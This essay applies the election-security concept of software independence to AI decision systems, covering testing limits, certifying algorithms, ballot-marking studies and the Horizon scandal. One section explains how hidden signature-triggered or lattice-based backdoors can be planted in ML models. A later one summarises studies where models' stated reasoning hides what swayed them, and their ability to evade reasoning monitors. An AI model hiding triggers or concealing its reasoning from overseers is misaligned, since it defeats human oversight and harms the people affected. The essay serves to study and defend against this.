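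The other condition is that real cases come from the same population as the test cases. Suppose the agency's system wrongly refuses everyone with a certain rare disease, and that one old claim in 10,000 involved it. A sample of 3,000 old claims would probably contain none, so the system could pass every test, and the bound of one in 1,000 would be correct for the old claims. If the disease then spreads until it accounts for one new claim in 50, the system will wrongly refuse 2% of claimants, or 2,000 people a year. That is 20 times the bound, which the laboratory calculated correctly but for a different population of claims.

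An attacker can create the same gap deliberately, by looking for the rare input on which the system fails and submitting exactly that.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build a hidden backdoor into a model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to the bank's customers.

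"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, each of which rests on an assumption from cryptography. The first assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography assumes this too. If it holds, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and nobody can detect it by feeding the model inputs and looking at the outputs. The trainer builds in a check for a digital signature. If part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the backdoor sets the output. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

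The second result holds even when examiners can look inside the model. It covers random Fourier features, a particular way of training a small network, and assumes that certain problems about geometric lattices are hard, as much of the newer cryptography does. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

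Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version the key gives its owner no real advantage, because people without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. But they also show how to hide a backdoor in deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to detect it. This backdoor's key lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. The networks have to meet some conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input.

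Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who can only poison the training data are in a weaker position. If the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on doctored examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it the same way, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with this. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. The proof also doesn't cover a trainer who controls the random numbers or sets the weights directly, so a dishonest vendor is a harder problem for the agency than an outsider who adds false records to the data.

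Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers. Whoever planted the errors can't predict which sums the program will receive. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. The method works because addition has a known structure. The paper's results for machine learning need something similar, for example that the right answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, and nobody has such a formula for whether a person is able to work.

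These theorems mean that a laboratory can't rule out a backdoor just by examining the finished model, though they are no evidence that a dishonest trainer has ever planted one. A backdoor could harm members of the public as well as the agency's finances. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority whose supplier has hidden a blacklist in the model, so that people the supplier dislikes are audited. A benefits model could similarly refuse people on a list.

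### The exception for formal proof

Rivest thinks it would be reasonable to ban voting systems whose results depend on correct software. If officials want to certify them anyway, he says, the manufacturer should publish the source code and submit a formal proof of correctness, perhaps one that meets one of the two highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. It would also have to be possible to prove that the system is running the certified version.

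A formal proof, which a computer can check, shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, even when there are too many inputs to test. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof covers only one program, which its developers designed to be provable. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry uses such methods to ensure that guidance software never crashes.

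The specification for counting votes is short. Each candidate's total must equal the number of valid ballots marked for that candidate. A whole internet voting system is harder to verify, because a proof about the server doesn't rule out malware on a voter's phone. But everyone agrees on what the system is supposed to do.

For most learned models, nobody can write the specification. To prove that the benefits system is correct, the agency would need a precise statement of the right decision for every possible file. If it had one, it could program the rule directly instead of learning it from past decisions. Kroll and colleagues add that laws are often vague on purpose, to leave room for later interpretation. The phrase "unable to work" is vague in this way, which is partly why doctors can disagree about a claim. Easier methods of proof would not solve this problem, because there would still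 be no agreed statement to prove.

Parts of the job do have specifications. The agency could demand proof that the system ignores a claimant's race, or that it never refuses anyone with a condition that qualifies automatically. Ordinary code wrapped around the model could enforce the second requirement, and that code would be short enough to verify. But the agency wanted a learned model for the remaining claims, where someone has to judge from the medical records whether a person can work.

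## Software independence: checking the result instead of the machine

Rivest's answer to the weakness of testing is to depend on it less. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". If people can use other evidence to check whether a particular result is right, the mistakes the laboratory missed matter much less.

Rivest developed this idea in 2006 with John Wack of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that helps develop American standards for voting equipment. They introduced the term software-independent for voting systems in which an undetected change or error in the software “cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome”. Park and colleagues value paper ballots for this property. Systems without it are software-dependent. The software in a software-independent system may still get the result wrong, but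 the error must be detectable.

Rivest excludes the software itself as evidence of a wrong result because it is too hard to evaluate. The evidence has to come from another source, such as paper ballots.

### Replacing all the software

Rivest classifies voting systems using the earlier thought experiment, in which an adversary secretly replaces the software and tries to change the result without being detected.

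On a touchscreen machine with no paper record, the adversary's program can show the voter the name she chose and store a vote for someone else. The machine is software-dependent because officials doing a recount can only add up the same false records again.

When voters mark paper ballots by hand and feed them into a scanner, the adversary's program can report false totals, but it can't alter the marks on the paper. A hand count would reveal the error, so this system is software-independent. This holds even if officials never open the ballot box, because the definition requires only that they could detect the error. Rivest still thinks they should always do some checking.

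Internet ballots usually have the same problem as votes on the touchscreen machine, because officials have only what the software delivered. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues write in *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) that paperless machines and existing internet voting systems require "total blind confidence" in the code. Cryptography might change this. In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza write that Remotegrity, which combines online voting with scratch-off cards sent by mail, appears to be software-independent. They write that this does not appear true of some versions of Helios, a widely used online system in which voters look up a receipt to check their votes. In those versions, an attacker who controlled the random numbers could give the same receipt to several people who voted the same way, then fill the unused places with false ballots.

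A voting system can also combine software-independent and software-dependent parts. Some polling places use an electronic list to record who has voted. If the list leaves no paper record, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters without trusting the list's software. Rivest classifies such a list as software-dependent, even if the scanner used with it is software-independent.

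### Detecting an error and correcting it

Finding out that a result is wrong doesn't always reveal the right one. A software-independent voting system is strongly software-independent if officials can correct a detected error without holding the election again, and weakly software-independent if they can't.

Rivest and Wack illustrate the difference with a touchscreen machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check. The machine is strongly software-independent if the law accepts the paper as the official ballot, because officials can then count the paper when the electronic totals turn out to be wrong. It is only weakly software-independent if the law lets officials use the paper only to detect that something went wrong.

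They also mention a voting system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes. Officials knew the votes were missing but could not recover them, so they had to rerun part of the election.

### The federal guidelines

Rivest and Wack wrote their paper for the committee drafting new federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. Version 2.0, adopted in February 2021, includes their idea as guideline 9.1. In NIST's wording, a fault in the software or hardware “cannot cause an undetectable change in election results”. The original definition did not cover hardware.

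The guideline doesn't mention paper, but the EAC (2025) says manufacturers typically meet it with paper-based systems that officials can audit. Verified Voting argued in its comments on the guidelines that, for the foreseeable future, only paper records that voters can check should be used to confirm an outcome.

VotingWorks' *Software Independence* describes how one manufacturer meets the requirement. Voters mark VotingWorks ballots by hand, without software, and the company's scanners produce records that auditors can compare with the paper ballots. Two systems from other manufacturers earned certification to version 2.0 in 2025, and the EAC (2026) listed five more under test in January 2026, including one from VotingWorks.

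Under guideline 9.1, a laboratory has to establish that a wrong result would leave evidence, whatever the cause, which is easier than establishing that the software is correct. For this reason, Rivest and Wack would accept less assurance about the code of a software-independent system. Jamroga and colleagues add that testing still helps elections run smoothly. A scanner that breaks down on election morning causes long queues even if the ballots are safe.

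### The definition in symbols

Jamroga and colleagues translated the definition into mathematics and found gaps in it. In their notation, P[S] is a whole voting system, including its people and procedures, running the correct software S. P[S′] is the same system with only the software changed, and m(P[S]) is the set of all such altered systems. The votes people cast are *v*. A run, E, is one complete election with all the evidence it produces, and exec(P[S], *v*) is the set of runs the system could produce from those votes. An audit, *a*, examines the evidence from a run and returns T if it accepts the result or F if it rejects it.

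In one of their versions, an election is software-independent if

∀ P[S′] ∈ m(P[S]), ∀ E′ ∈ exec(P[S′], *v*): (∃ E ∈ exec(P[S], *v*): result(E) = result(E′)) ∨ *a*(E′) = F

The symbols ∀, ∃ and ∨ mean "for every", "there is" and "or". So whatever the altered software does, each run either gives a result that the correct software could have given or fails the audit. I use "could have given" because more than one result may be correct, for example when the rules settle a tie by lot. A whole voting system is software-independent only if a single available audit works this way for every possible set of votes.

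An audit that rejected every result would satisfy this formula. Rivest and Wack's original wording doesn't rule out such an audit either, though they obviously didn't intend to allow it. Jamroga and colleagues therefore require every audit to be sound, meaning that it accepts every run of the correct software.

They also emphasise that whether a system is software-independent depends on the audits available. If the only audit that would expose a wrong result is illegal or too expensive, the system isn't software-independent. A new forensic method could make a software-dependent system software-independent without any change to the system.

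The original definition also sets no minimum chance of detection. Suppose officials publish an image of every paper ballot, and auditors recount all the images but compare only one randomly chosen ballot with its image. If the software altered 2% of the images, the auditors have only a 2% chance of catching the fraud. The system still meets the definition because detection is possible. Rivest had remarked in passing that the probability of detection must be sufficiently high.

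Jamroga and colleagues make this precise with two numbers. ε is the highest chance that the audit rejects a correct result, and δ is the highest chance that it accepts a wrong one, both calculated for the most damaging change to the software. An auditor who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random with probability *p* would have ε = *p* and δ = 1 − *p*, so the sum must be less than 1 for an audit to be useful. A full hand count of securely stored paper ballots brings both numbers to 0. A risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of the ballots, keeps ε at 0 and δ within a limit that officials set in advance.

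Even a system that meets the strictest version of software independence may not deserve the public's trust. Officials might never do the audit, or they might ignore what it finds. Somebody could also tamper with the ballots or the voter rolls, which the definition assumes are intact. Jamroga and colleagues describe an official who counts the paper ballots alone, compares her total with the scanner's, and announces the result if they match. Altered software can't change the result without her noticing, so the system is software-independent. But she could announce a false result, and nobody else could tell. They conclude that software independence is necessary for a verifiable outcome but not sufficient.

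### From election outcomes to decisions

In the formula, S stands for whichever part of the system people don't want to rely on. Jamroga and colleagues note that it could cover hardware or people as well as code. They don't discuss AI, but S could also be a learned model. If "decision" replaces "election outcome", an AI-assisted process is software-independent when an undetected change or error in the AI system can't cause an undetectable change or error in a decision. Rivest's thought experiment then becomes whether anyone could tell, from evidence that didn't come from the model, that somebody had secretly replaced the benefits agency's model with one that refused whomever he chose.

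This is harder than in elections, partly because every claim at the agency has its own outcome. An election combines thousands of ballots into one outcome, so a random sample of ballots can support that outcome. But finding 500 correct decisions in a sample of claims doesn't show that the next claimant got the right one.

The other difference is that the formula compares each result with what the correct software could have produced. As the previous section explained, nobody can specify that for most learned models.

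How much these differences matter depends on the use. The table applies the definition to six of them.

| Use of AI | What would reveal a wrong output | Is it software-independent? |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof checked in Lean | The proof checker rejects a step | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| A staff schedule checked against constraints | A short program finds a broken constraint | Yes, for the constraints that somebody wrote down |
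| A scan read by AI and by a radiologist | The radiologist disagrees, or a biopsy or later illness contradicts the reading | Partly, if the radiologist reads the scan separately |
| A decision on a benefit claim | Someone decides the claim again from the original file | For clear errors, but not for borderline claims |
| A bail risk score | Missed hearings and new arrests among many released defendants | Not for an individual score |
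| A recommendation of a military target | Separate intelligence before a strike, or an investigation afterwards | Only if separate intelligence exists, and never strongly after a strike |

### Programs that prove their own answers

The first two uses do well because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People have long taken advantage of this. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that the mathematician al-Khwarizmi described a partial check for multiplication in his book on algebra.

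A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues use the term, takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* and a witness *w*, which is a proof that *y* is the right answer for *x*. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts or rejects the answer. This certifies one answer, whereas the EAC certifies a whole system before anyone uses it.

Suppose a manager wants to divide her staff between two shifts, keeping apart any two people who refuse to work together. If the program finds a schedule that does this, the schedule is the witness. The checker goes through the list of incompatible pairs and confirms that the two people in each pair are on different shifts.

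If the program reports that no such schedule exists, it needs a different witness. It might point out that Ann won't work with Bob, Bob won't work with Carol, and Carol won't work with Ann. The manager can see that two of these three must end up on the same shift. The same is true of any ring with an odd number of people, and there is such a ring whenever the task is impossible. The manager doesn't need to know that such a ring always exists, or how the program found this one, to be certain that the answer is right.

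Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this method after an embarrassing mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a network could be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the program had a bug and reported that some networks couldn't be drawn this way when they could. The corrected program supplies a witness for either answer. It is 900 lines long, and its checkers total 130.

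The checker also has to use the original input. To check that a program has sorted a list, for example, it must confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the original list, because the program might have replaced the list with one that was easier to sort.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier developed a theory of checking ordinary programs, which don't supply witnesses. Their checker runs the program on additional inputs and looks for answers that can't all be right. A research grant summary on Grantome illustrates this with programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program reports that they are the same, it can show which points correspond.

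If the program reports that the two networks are different, the checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, and tests whether the program matches the result to the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled network could have come from either, so the program has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. A false claim of difference has about one chance in a million of passing 20 such tests.

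McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow checkers to be complicated programs but assume they are correct. Their own checkers must be simple, and people must be able to understand why the witness proves the answer. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, go further and formally verify the checkers. They say existing tools can do this, although verifying the complex algorithms themselves is still too difficult.

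When a task has a good checker, any answer that passes is correct, even if the program that produced it contains one of the undetectable backdoors described in the previous section. An attacker could still make the program fail, or control which of several correct answers it gives.

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. In the terms used above, the proof is the witness and the kernel is the checker.

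This approach suits AI especially well in mathematics. Suppose a team of AI agents writes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the kernel accepts it. Mathematicians can then accept the proof, however many other attempts failed, without knowing how often the agents make mistakes or whether they behave differently during tests.

The proof checker still has to be right. An error in its kernel could let a false proof through, which is one reason to keep kernels small. Checking the same proof with another program written by different people also helps. Jamroga and colleagues defend the use of software in election audits on similar grounds, since anyone can rewrite the auditing program and compare the results if the inputs and the method are public.

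The statement being proved also has to be right, and no proof checker can confirm that it means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they don't include negatives. Someone who forgot this when writing a minus sign could validly prove a different claim from the one they intended. A reader also has to check which assumptions the proof uses, since a proof that assumes its conclusion would pass the checker.

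Fermat's statement fits on one line, so a reader can compare the formal version with the familiar one. A theorem that depends on several pages of new definitions requires more care, because a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

Checking a staff schedule has the same limitation. The schedule might satisfy every written rule and still give one nurse all the night shifts, because nobody thought to write a rule against that. Writing a checker can at least reveal hidden assumptions. When Mehlhorn and Näher wrote one for another LEDA program, they discovered that their specification had assumed every point in a network was connected to some other point.

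### Decisions without a cheap check

McConnell and colleagues point out that nobody can write a checker unless the problem is rigorously defined. The other four uses in the table involve judgments or predictions, so people have to look for other evidence of error.

A radiologist who reads a scan without first seeing an AI system's answer can reveal the system's mistake by reaching a different conclusion. If they disagree, a biopsy may settle which is right. If both miss a tumour, the hospital will detect the error only when the patient later becomes ill, and by then it may be too late to correct it with treatment.

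A second AI system would be a weaker check than a radiologist. Rivest and Wack rejected the idea of having a second vendor's machine keep its own record of the votes, because both records would depend on software. Two AI systems trained on similar scans might miss the same tumours.

The radiologist can lose her independence in less obvious ways. Rivest and Wack note that a blind voter who uses software to read a paper ballot aloud may lack the check other voters have. A radiologist who sees only an image the AI system has already processed has a similar problem. If a hospital sends her only the scans the system marks as suspicious, she never sees the tumours it missed.

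**Benefit claims.** The invented agency can ask an examiner to decide a claim again from the original form and medical records. If the system overlooked an old hospital record that clearly proves a disability, the examiner can find it, and the agency can pay what it owes without reopening any other claim. For errors like this, the process can be strongly software-independent. But the examiner needs the original file, just as the sorting checker needs the original list, because a summary written by the AI system might leave out the record that the system overlooked.

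When competent doctors could reasonably decide a borderline claim either way, however, a sound audit has to accept both granting and refusing the benefit. An auditor therefore can't detect some errors from any single file. Jamroga and colleagues describe the same problem with tied elections. If the software is supposed to break ties at random but always picks Alice, each of her victories is a permissible result, and nobody can detect the bias from one election.

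The agency's system might similarly refuse every borderline claim from people with one disease and grant all other borderline claims. An examiner who reviewed any one of these decisions would find it defensible. Software resilience, as Jamroga and colleagues use the term, is a stricter property. It requires that altered software neither add wrong results nor rule out any correct ones. To look for violations, the agency would have to compare many borderline decisions with one another.

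A bail risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. If a defendant with a score of 20% is arrested again, that doesn't show the score was wrong, since about one in five people with that score would be expected to be arrested again. A court can learn more from groups. If it releases 1,000 defendants with a score of 20% and 400 are arrested again, the scores were much too low.

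The opposite error is harder to find. If the system scores some defendants too high and judges detain them, nobody learns how they would have behaved if released, so the evidence that could prove the scores wrong never exists. When a score is a sum of points from a published table, a defence lawyer can check the arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether the points predict anything.

**Military targets.** Suppose an AI system identifies a building as an enemy command post. An analyst could catch a mistake by checking a source the system did not select or process, such as a recent photograph or a witness nearby. If she sees only the images the system chose and labelled, she is in much the same position as an election official holding a printout of an internet ballot. The printout contains only what the software sent, even though it looks like independent evidence.

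After a strike, investigators who can reach the building may be able to establish who was in it. By then nobody can undo the decision, so the process can't be strongly software-independent. Only a check made before the attack, using evidence that doesn't depend on the system, could protect the people inside.

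## The independent record, and whether people check it

The third premise of the case against internet voting is that online voters leave no independent record, such as a paper ballot they have checked. At a polling place, a voter can mark a ballot by hand or have a computer print it, and election researchers disagree about whether a printed ballot is good evidence. The results of their experiments on this question are also relevant to human review of AI decisions.

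### Ink and printouts

A voter who fills in an oval with a pen makes the record herself. The scanner reads the ballot afterwards and can't move her mark from one name to another.

Software does play one part before that, in laying out the blank ballot. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, consider an attacker who swaps two names on the ballot while the scanner still expects the original order. The scanner would then count votes for Alice as votes for Bob. But a person reading the ballots in an audit would see the marks next to Alice's name and discover the fraud.

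A ballot-marking device is a computer that records the voter's choices, usually by touchscreen, and prints a completed ballot. The voter normally carries this ballot to a scanner. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the American split at 69% hand-marked paper ballots, 27% ballot-marking devices and 4% paperless machines.

Both kinds of ballot can be recounted by hand. But if malicious software shows a vote for Alice on the screen and prints one for Bob, even a perfect recount will count a vote for Bob. Only the voter can catch the error, and she has to do so before she puts the ballot in the scanner. A printout is therefore an independent record only to the extent that voters read it.

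Georgia requires ballot marking devices for in-person voting, and their printouts carry a QR code as well as text. The scanner counts the code, which voters can't read. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019), the main defense of the devices, treats this as the lesser danger, because a single ballot whose code and text disagree would prove that something was wrong. Wallach would still remove the codes. Georgia's legislature set a July 2026 deadline for removing them, then postponed it until 2028 (ABC News, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote* (Groves, 2026) reports that the candidates for secretary of state also disagreed about what should come next, with the Republican preferring hand-marked ballots and the Democrat preferring machines.

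### Whether voters notice

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They modified old voting machines to print ballots with 13 races from the city's latest midterm election. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new machine. On every printout, one race differed from what the voter had chosen.

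Of the 91 people who had no special prompting, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Only six of the 91, or 6.6%, told a poll worker that something was wrong.

Bernhard and colleagues then tried to improve on this. A sign above the scanner made no significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. A reminder before voting didn't help significantly either. When a poll worker spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, about 14% reported the error. The best method was to give voters a written list of candidates to vote for and then ask, "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" Eighteen of the 21 people in that group reported the error. That group was small, however, and election officials can't tell real voters whom to vote for, although they can encourage them to bring their own list.

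Haynes and Hood watched more than 4,000 voters in 39 Georgia precincts on Election Day 2020. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained their study the next year through a public records request.

| Time spent looking at the printout | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Did not check it at all | 20% |
| Less than one second | 31% |
| One to five seconds | 30% |
| More than five seconds | 19% |

Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, whose office commissioned the study, took the result as proof that the votes counted were the ones voters intended. The study can't show that, because observers timed how long voters looked but nobody tested whether those voters would have noticed a mistake. Appel and colleagues cite observations in Tennessee, where voters who looked at all spent an average of four seconds on at least eighteen choices.

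People also overstate how much they check. In a survey by the Center for Election Innovation & Research, 90% of Georgians who had used the devices said they had double-checked their printouts. The survey and the observations covered different samples, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 90% and 49%.

Defenders of the devices reply that voters can find errors if they try. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, ran a mock election with 108 people in Houston. Only 25 examined their printouts, but 76% of them noticed the changes to their votes. Repeated instructions raised the share who examined the printout from 2% to 44%.

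In a follow-up study, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told 64 people to look for errors and let them keep the list of candidates they had voted from. The participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. That figure slightly overstates how well they detected errors, because most contests contained none. If the groups in the experiment were equal in size, about 224 contests contained an error and participants missed three of them, a detection rate of almost 99%. Checking a ballot with 40 contests took them nearly four minutes.

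These experiments suggest that most voters could protect themselves by checking the record, but don't. That is more hopeful than if they couldn't, because officials can change what poll workers say. But nobody has yet shown that a real polling place can get most voters to spend four minutes checking.

### The argument over the devices

Appel and colleagues give an example in which malicious software alters 5% of ballots, 10% of voters check carefully, and half of those notice the error. Then one voter in 400 asks for a new ballot, and 4.75% of the votes stay altered, enough to overturn a lead of nine percentage points. The voters who complain can't prove that they didn't press the wrong button. Even if officials believed these voters, they couldn't work out who had really won. Appel and colleagues conclude that anyone who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so.

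Bernhard and colleagues show that the number of complaints depends heavily on how well voters check their ballots. Suppose a candidate leads by 1% at a polling place with 1,000 voters, which is a lead of ten votes. To cancel it, an attacker needs five switched votes to go uncorrected. If voters correct 20% of altered ballots, the attacker must alter about six, and on average 1.25 voters complain. If they correct 80%, the attacker must alter 25, and 20 voters complain. Officials would probably overlook one or two complaints but investigate 20.

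Wallach's defense begins with the devices' advantages. They offer large text, audio and many languages, prevent people from voting for too many candidates, and can warn a voter who has skipped a race. In Broward County, Florida, in 2018, a potentially significant number of people missed the Senate race because it was printed under a long block of instructions. To catch malicious devices, Wallach proposes that officials test them during the election and watch for an unusual number of requests for replacement ballots. If a device alters 1% of ballots at random, 500 tests have a 99% chance of catching it.

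Stark and Xie (2019), in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, reply that an attacker needn't alter votes at random. The software could alter votes only for people who use the audio interface around lunchtime, and testers would have to imitate those voters to catch it. They add that half of American counties had fewer than 3,000 voters in 2018, so 500 tests would be a large burden and a rise in replacement ballots would be hard to distinguish from chance.

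Wallach has the better case in a place the size of Houston, but not in small contests. By Wallach's own calculation, 300 random tests across Houston's county would have only about a 10% chance of catching 400 altered votes in one of its smaller cities. Both sides accept that if officials find a malicious device, they may have to rerun the election, because nobody can recover what the voters wanted.

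Voters who can't follow the advice to use a pen still need the devices. A blind voter can't read the printout unaided, so some of the voters who have to use the devices get the weakest record.

Hand-marked ballots are good evidence only if officials look after them. *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024) reports that workers in Georgia's most populous county counted some ballots more than once in 2020, and that the hand audit's published totals omitted at least 11 of the county's tally sheets, with more than 3,900 votes. The statewide margin was under 12,000 votes. Stark found no indication of widespread fraud, and all three statewide counts had Joe Biden ahead. But officials who can't account for every ballot will have trouble using the ballots to convince a losing candidate of the result.

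### What could serve as the ballot in an AI decision

Election researchers ask who made a printout, when, and whether the system could have shaped it. The same questions apply to any record of an AI decision. The table applies them to four records that the invented benefits agency might keep.

| Record | Who makes it | When | Could the system shape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's form and medical records | The claimant and her doctors | Before the decision | No, if the agency keeps the originals out of its reach |
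| The system's logs | The system or the software around it | During the decision | Yes, unless a separate computer keeps them |
| The model's stated reasons | The model | During or after the decision | Yes, completely |
| A human reviewer's note | An employee | Usually after she sees the system's answer | Yes, by influencing what she looks at and expects |

The claimant's own documents come closest to a hand-marked ballot. People with no connection to the system wrote them before it acted. They are better than a ballot in one way, because the claimant can keep a copy, which ballot secrecy prevents a voter from doing.

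This advantage shrinks if AI helps create the documents. If the agency replaces its form with a chatbot that interviews claimants and writes up their answers, the write-up resembles a printout from a ballot-marking device. It is good evidence only if the claimant reads and corrects it. The same is true of a doctor's notes if software drafted them from a recording of the appointment.

The documents also prove less than a ballot does, because they don't settle whether the claimant can work. They might contain errors or lies, whereas a valid vote can't be untrue.

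### Logs and the Horizon scandal

A log can record which file the system read, which version of the model ran and what answer it gave. European law will require many high-risk AI systems to keep logs, and engineers need them to trace faults. But a system's own log depends on the same software as the decision, and an intruder may be able to edit it, as happened in the Washington, D.C., trial.

The agency can have a separate computer copy everything that goes into and out of the model, and make sure the model has no way to change the copies. The copies would be good evidence of what the system did, but they would not show that the decision was right.

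Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts trust a computer's record. Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, was ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, not AI. It calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and some went to prison.

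The cash in the till was an independent record, because anyone could count it. The figure it was supposed to match came only from Horizon. A shortfall could mean that someone had taken money or that the software had miscalculated, and recounting the cash couldn't show which. Subpostmasters had little access to the data that might have cleared them. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

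The law made it harder for them to defend themselves. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or the result of wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts then presumed a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and a subpostmaster had to find that evidence in a system she couldn't inspect.

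The Law Commission's reasoning is almost the reverse of the case against internet voting, which assumes that serious software errors can go unnoticed. Horizon is evidence for that assumption. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

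In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption. Restoring the old rule could be a burden, because prosecutors constantly rely on text messages, breathalyser readings and the like. It would be easier to ask for more proof when the software's calculation is the main evidence of wrongdoing. This would be the case if the benefits agency accused a claimant of fraud because its AI system had flagged her.

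### Reasons that a model gives

Language models can explain their decisions, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Because the model writes this text itself, the text is not an independent record of how the model reached its decision. Several experiments have tested whether it is accurate.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When a hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

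Models can also produce false reasons without any hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

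Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks hard enough to need written steps. A model could easily use the hints in the first experiment without writing anything down. In a benefits decision, a model may need written steps to weigh a long medical file, but it wouldn't need any to be swayed by a claimant's postcode.

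All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may well be different for newer ones. But even if a model's stated reasons were always true, they wouldn't be an independent record, because the model would be their only source, just as Horizon was the only source for its figures.

Stated reasons are still useful for finding errors. If the agency writes that it refused a claim because the claimant has no hospital record from the past two years, she can send in the record. The stated reason helps her find the error, and the record is the evidence. A vaguer reason, such as "your condition is not severe enough", gives her much less to check.

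### The reviewer who does not read the file

Many organisations have a person approve what an AI system recommends, and some laws require human oversight. The reviewer's note is independent evidence if she reads the original file and reaches her own conclusion. But she could leave the same note after reading only the system's summary and clicking "agree", like a voter who puts her printed ballot in the scanner without looking at it.

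Her workload affects how much she can check. The 50 human examiners imagined earlier would each decide eight claims a day, or about one an hour. If the agency replaced them with five reviewers, each would have 80 claims a day, or six minutes per claim. Suppose that the system wrongly refuses 5,000 people a year, and that reviewers open the file in 40% of those cases and spot the mistake in half of the files they open. They would catch 1,000 of the wrongful refusals. The other 4,000 people would still be refused, with a note on file confirming that a human had reviewed the decision.

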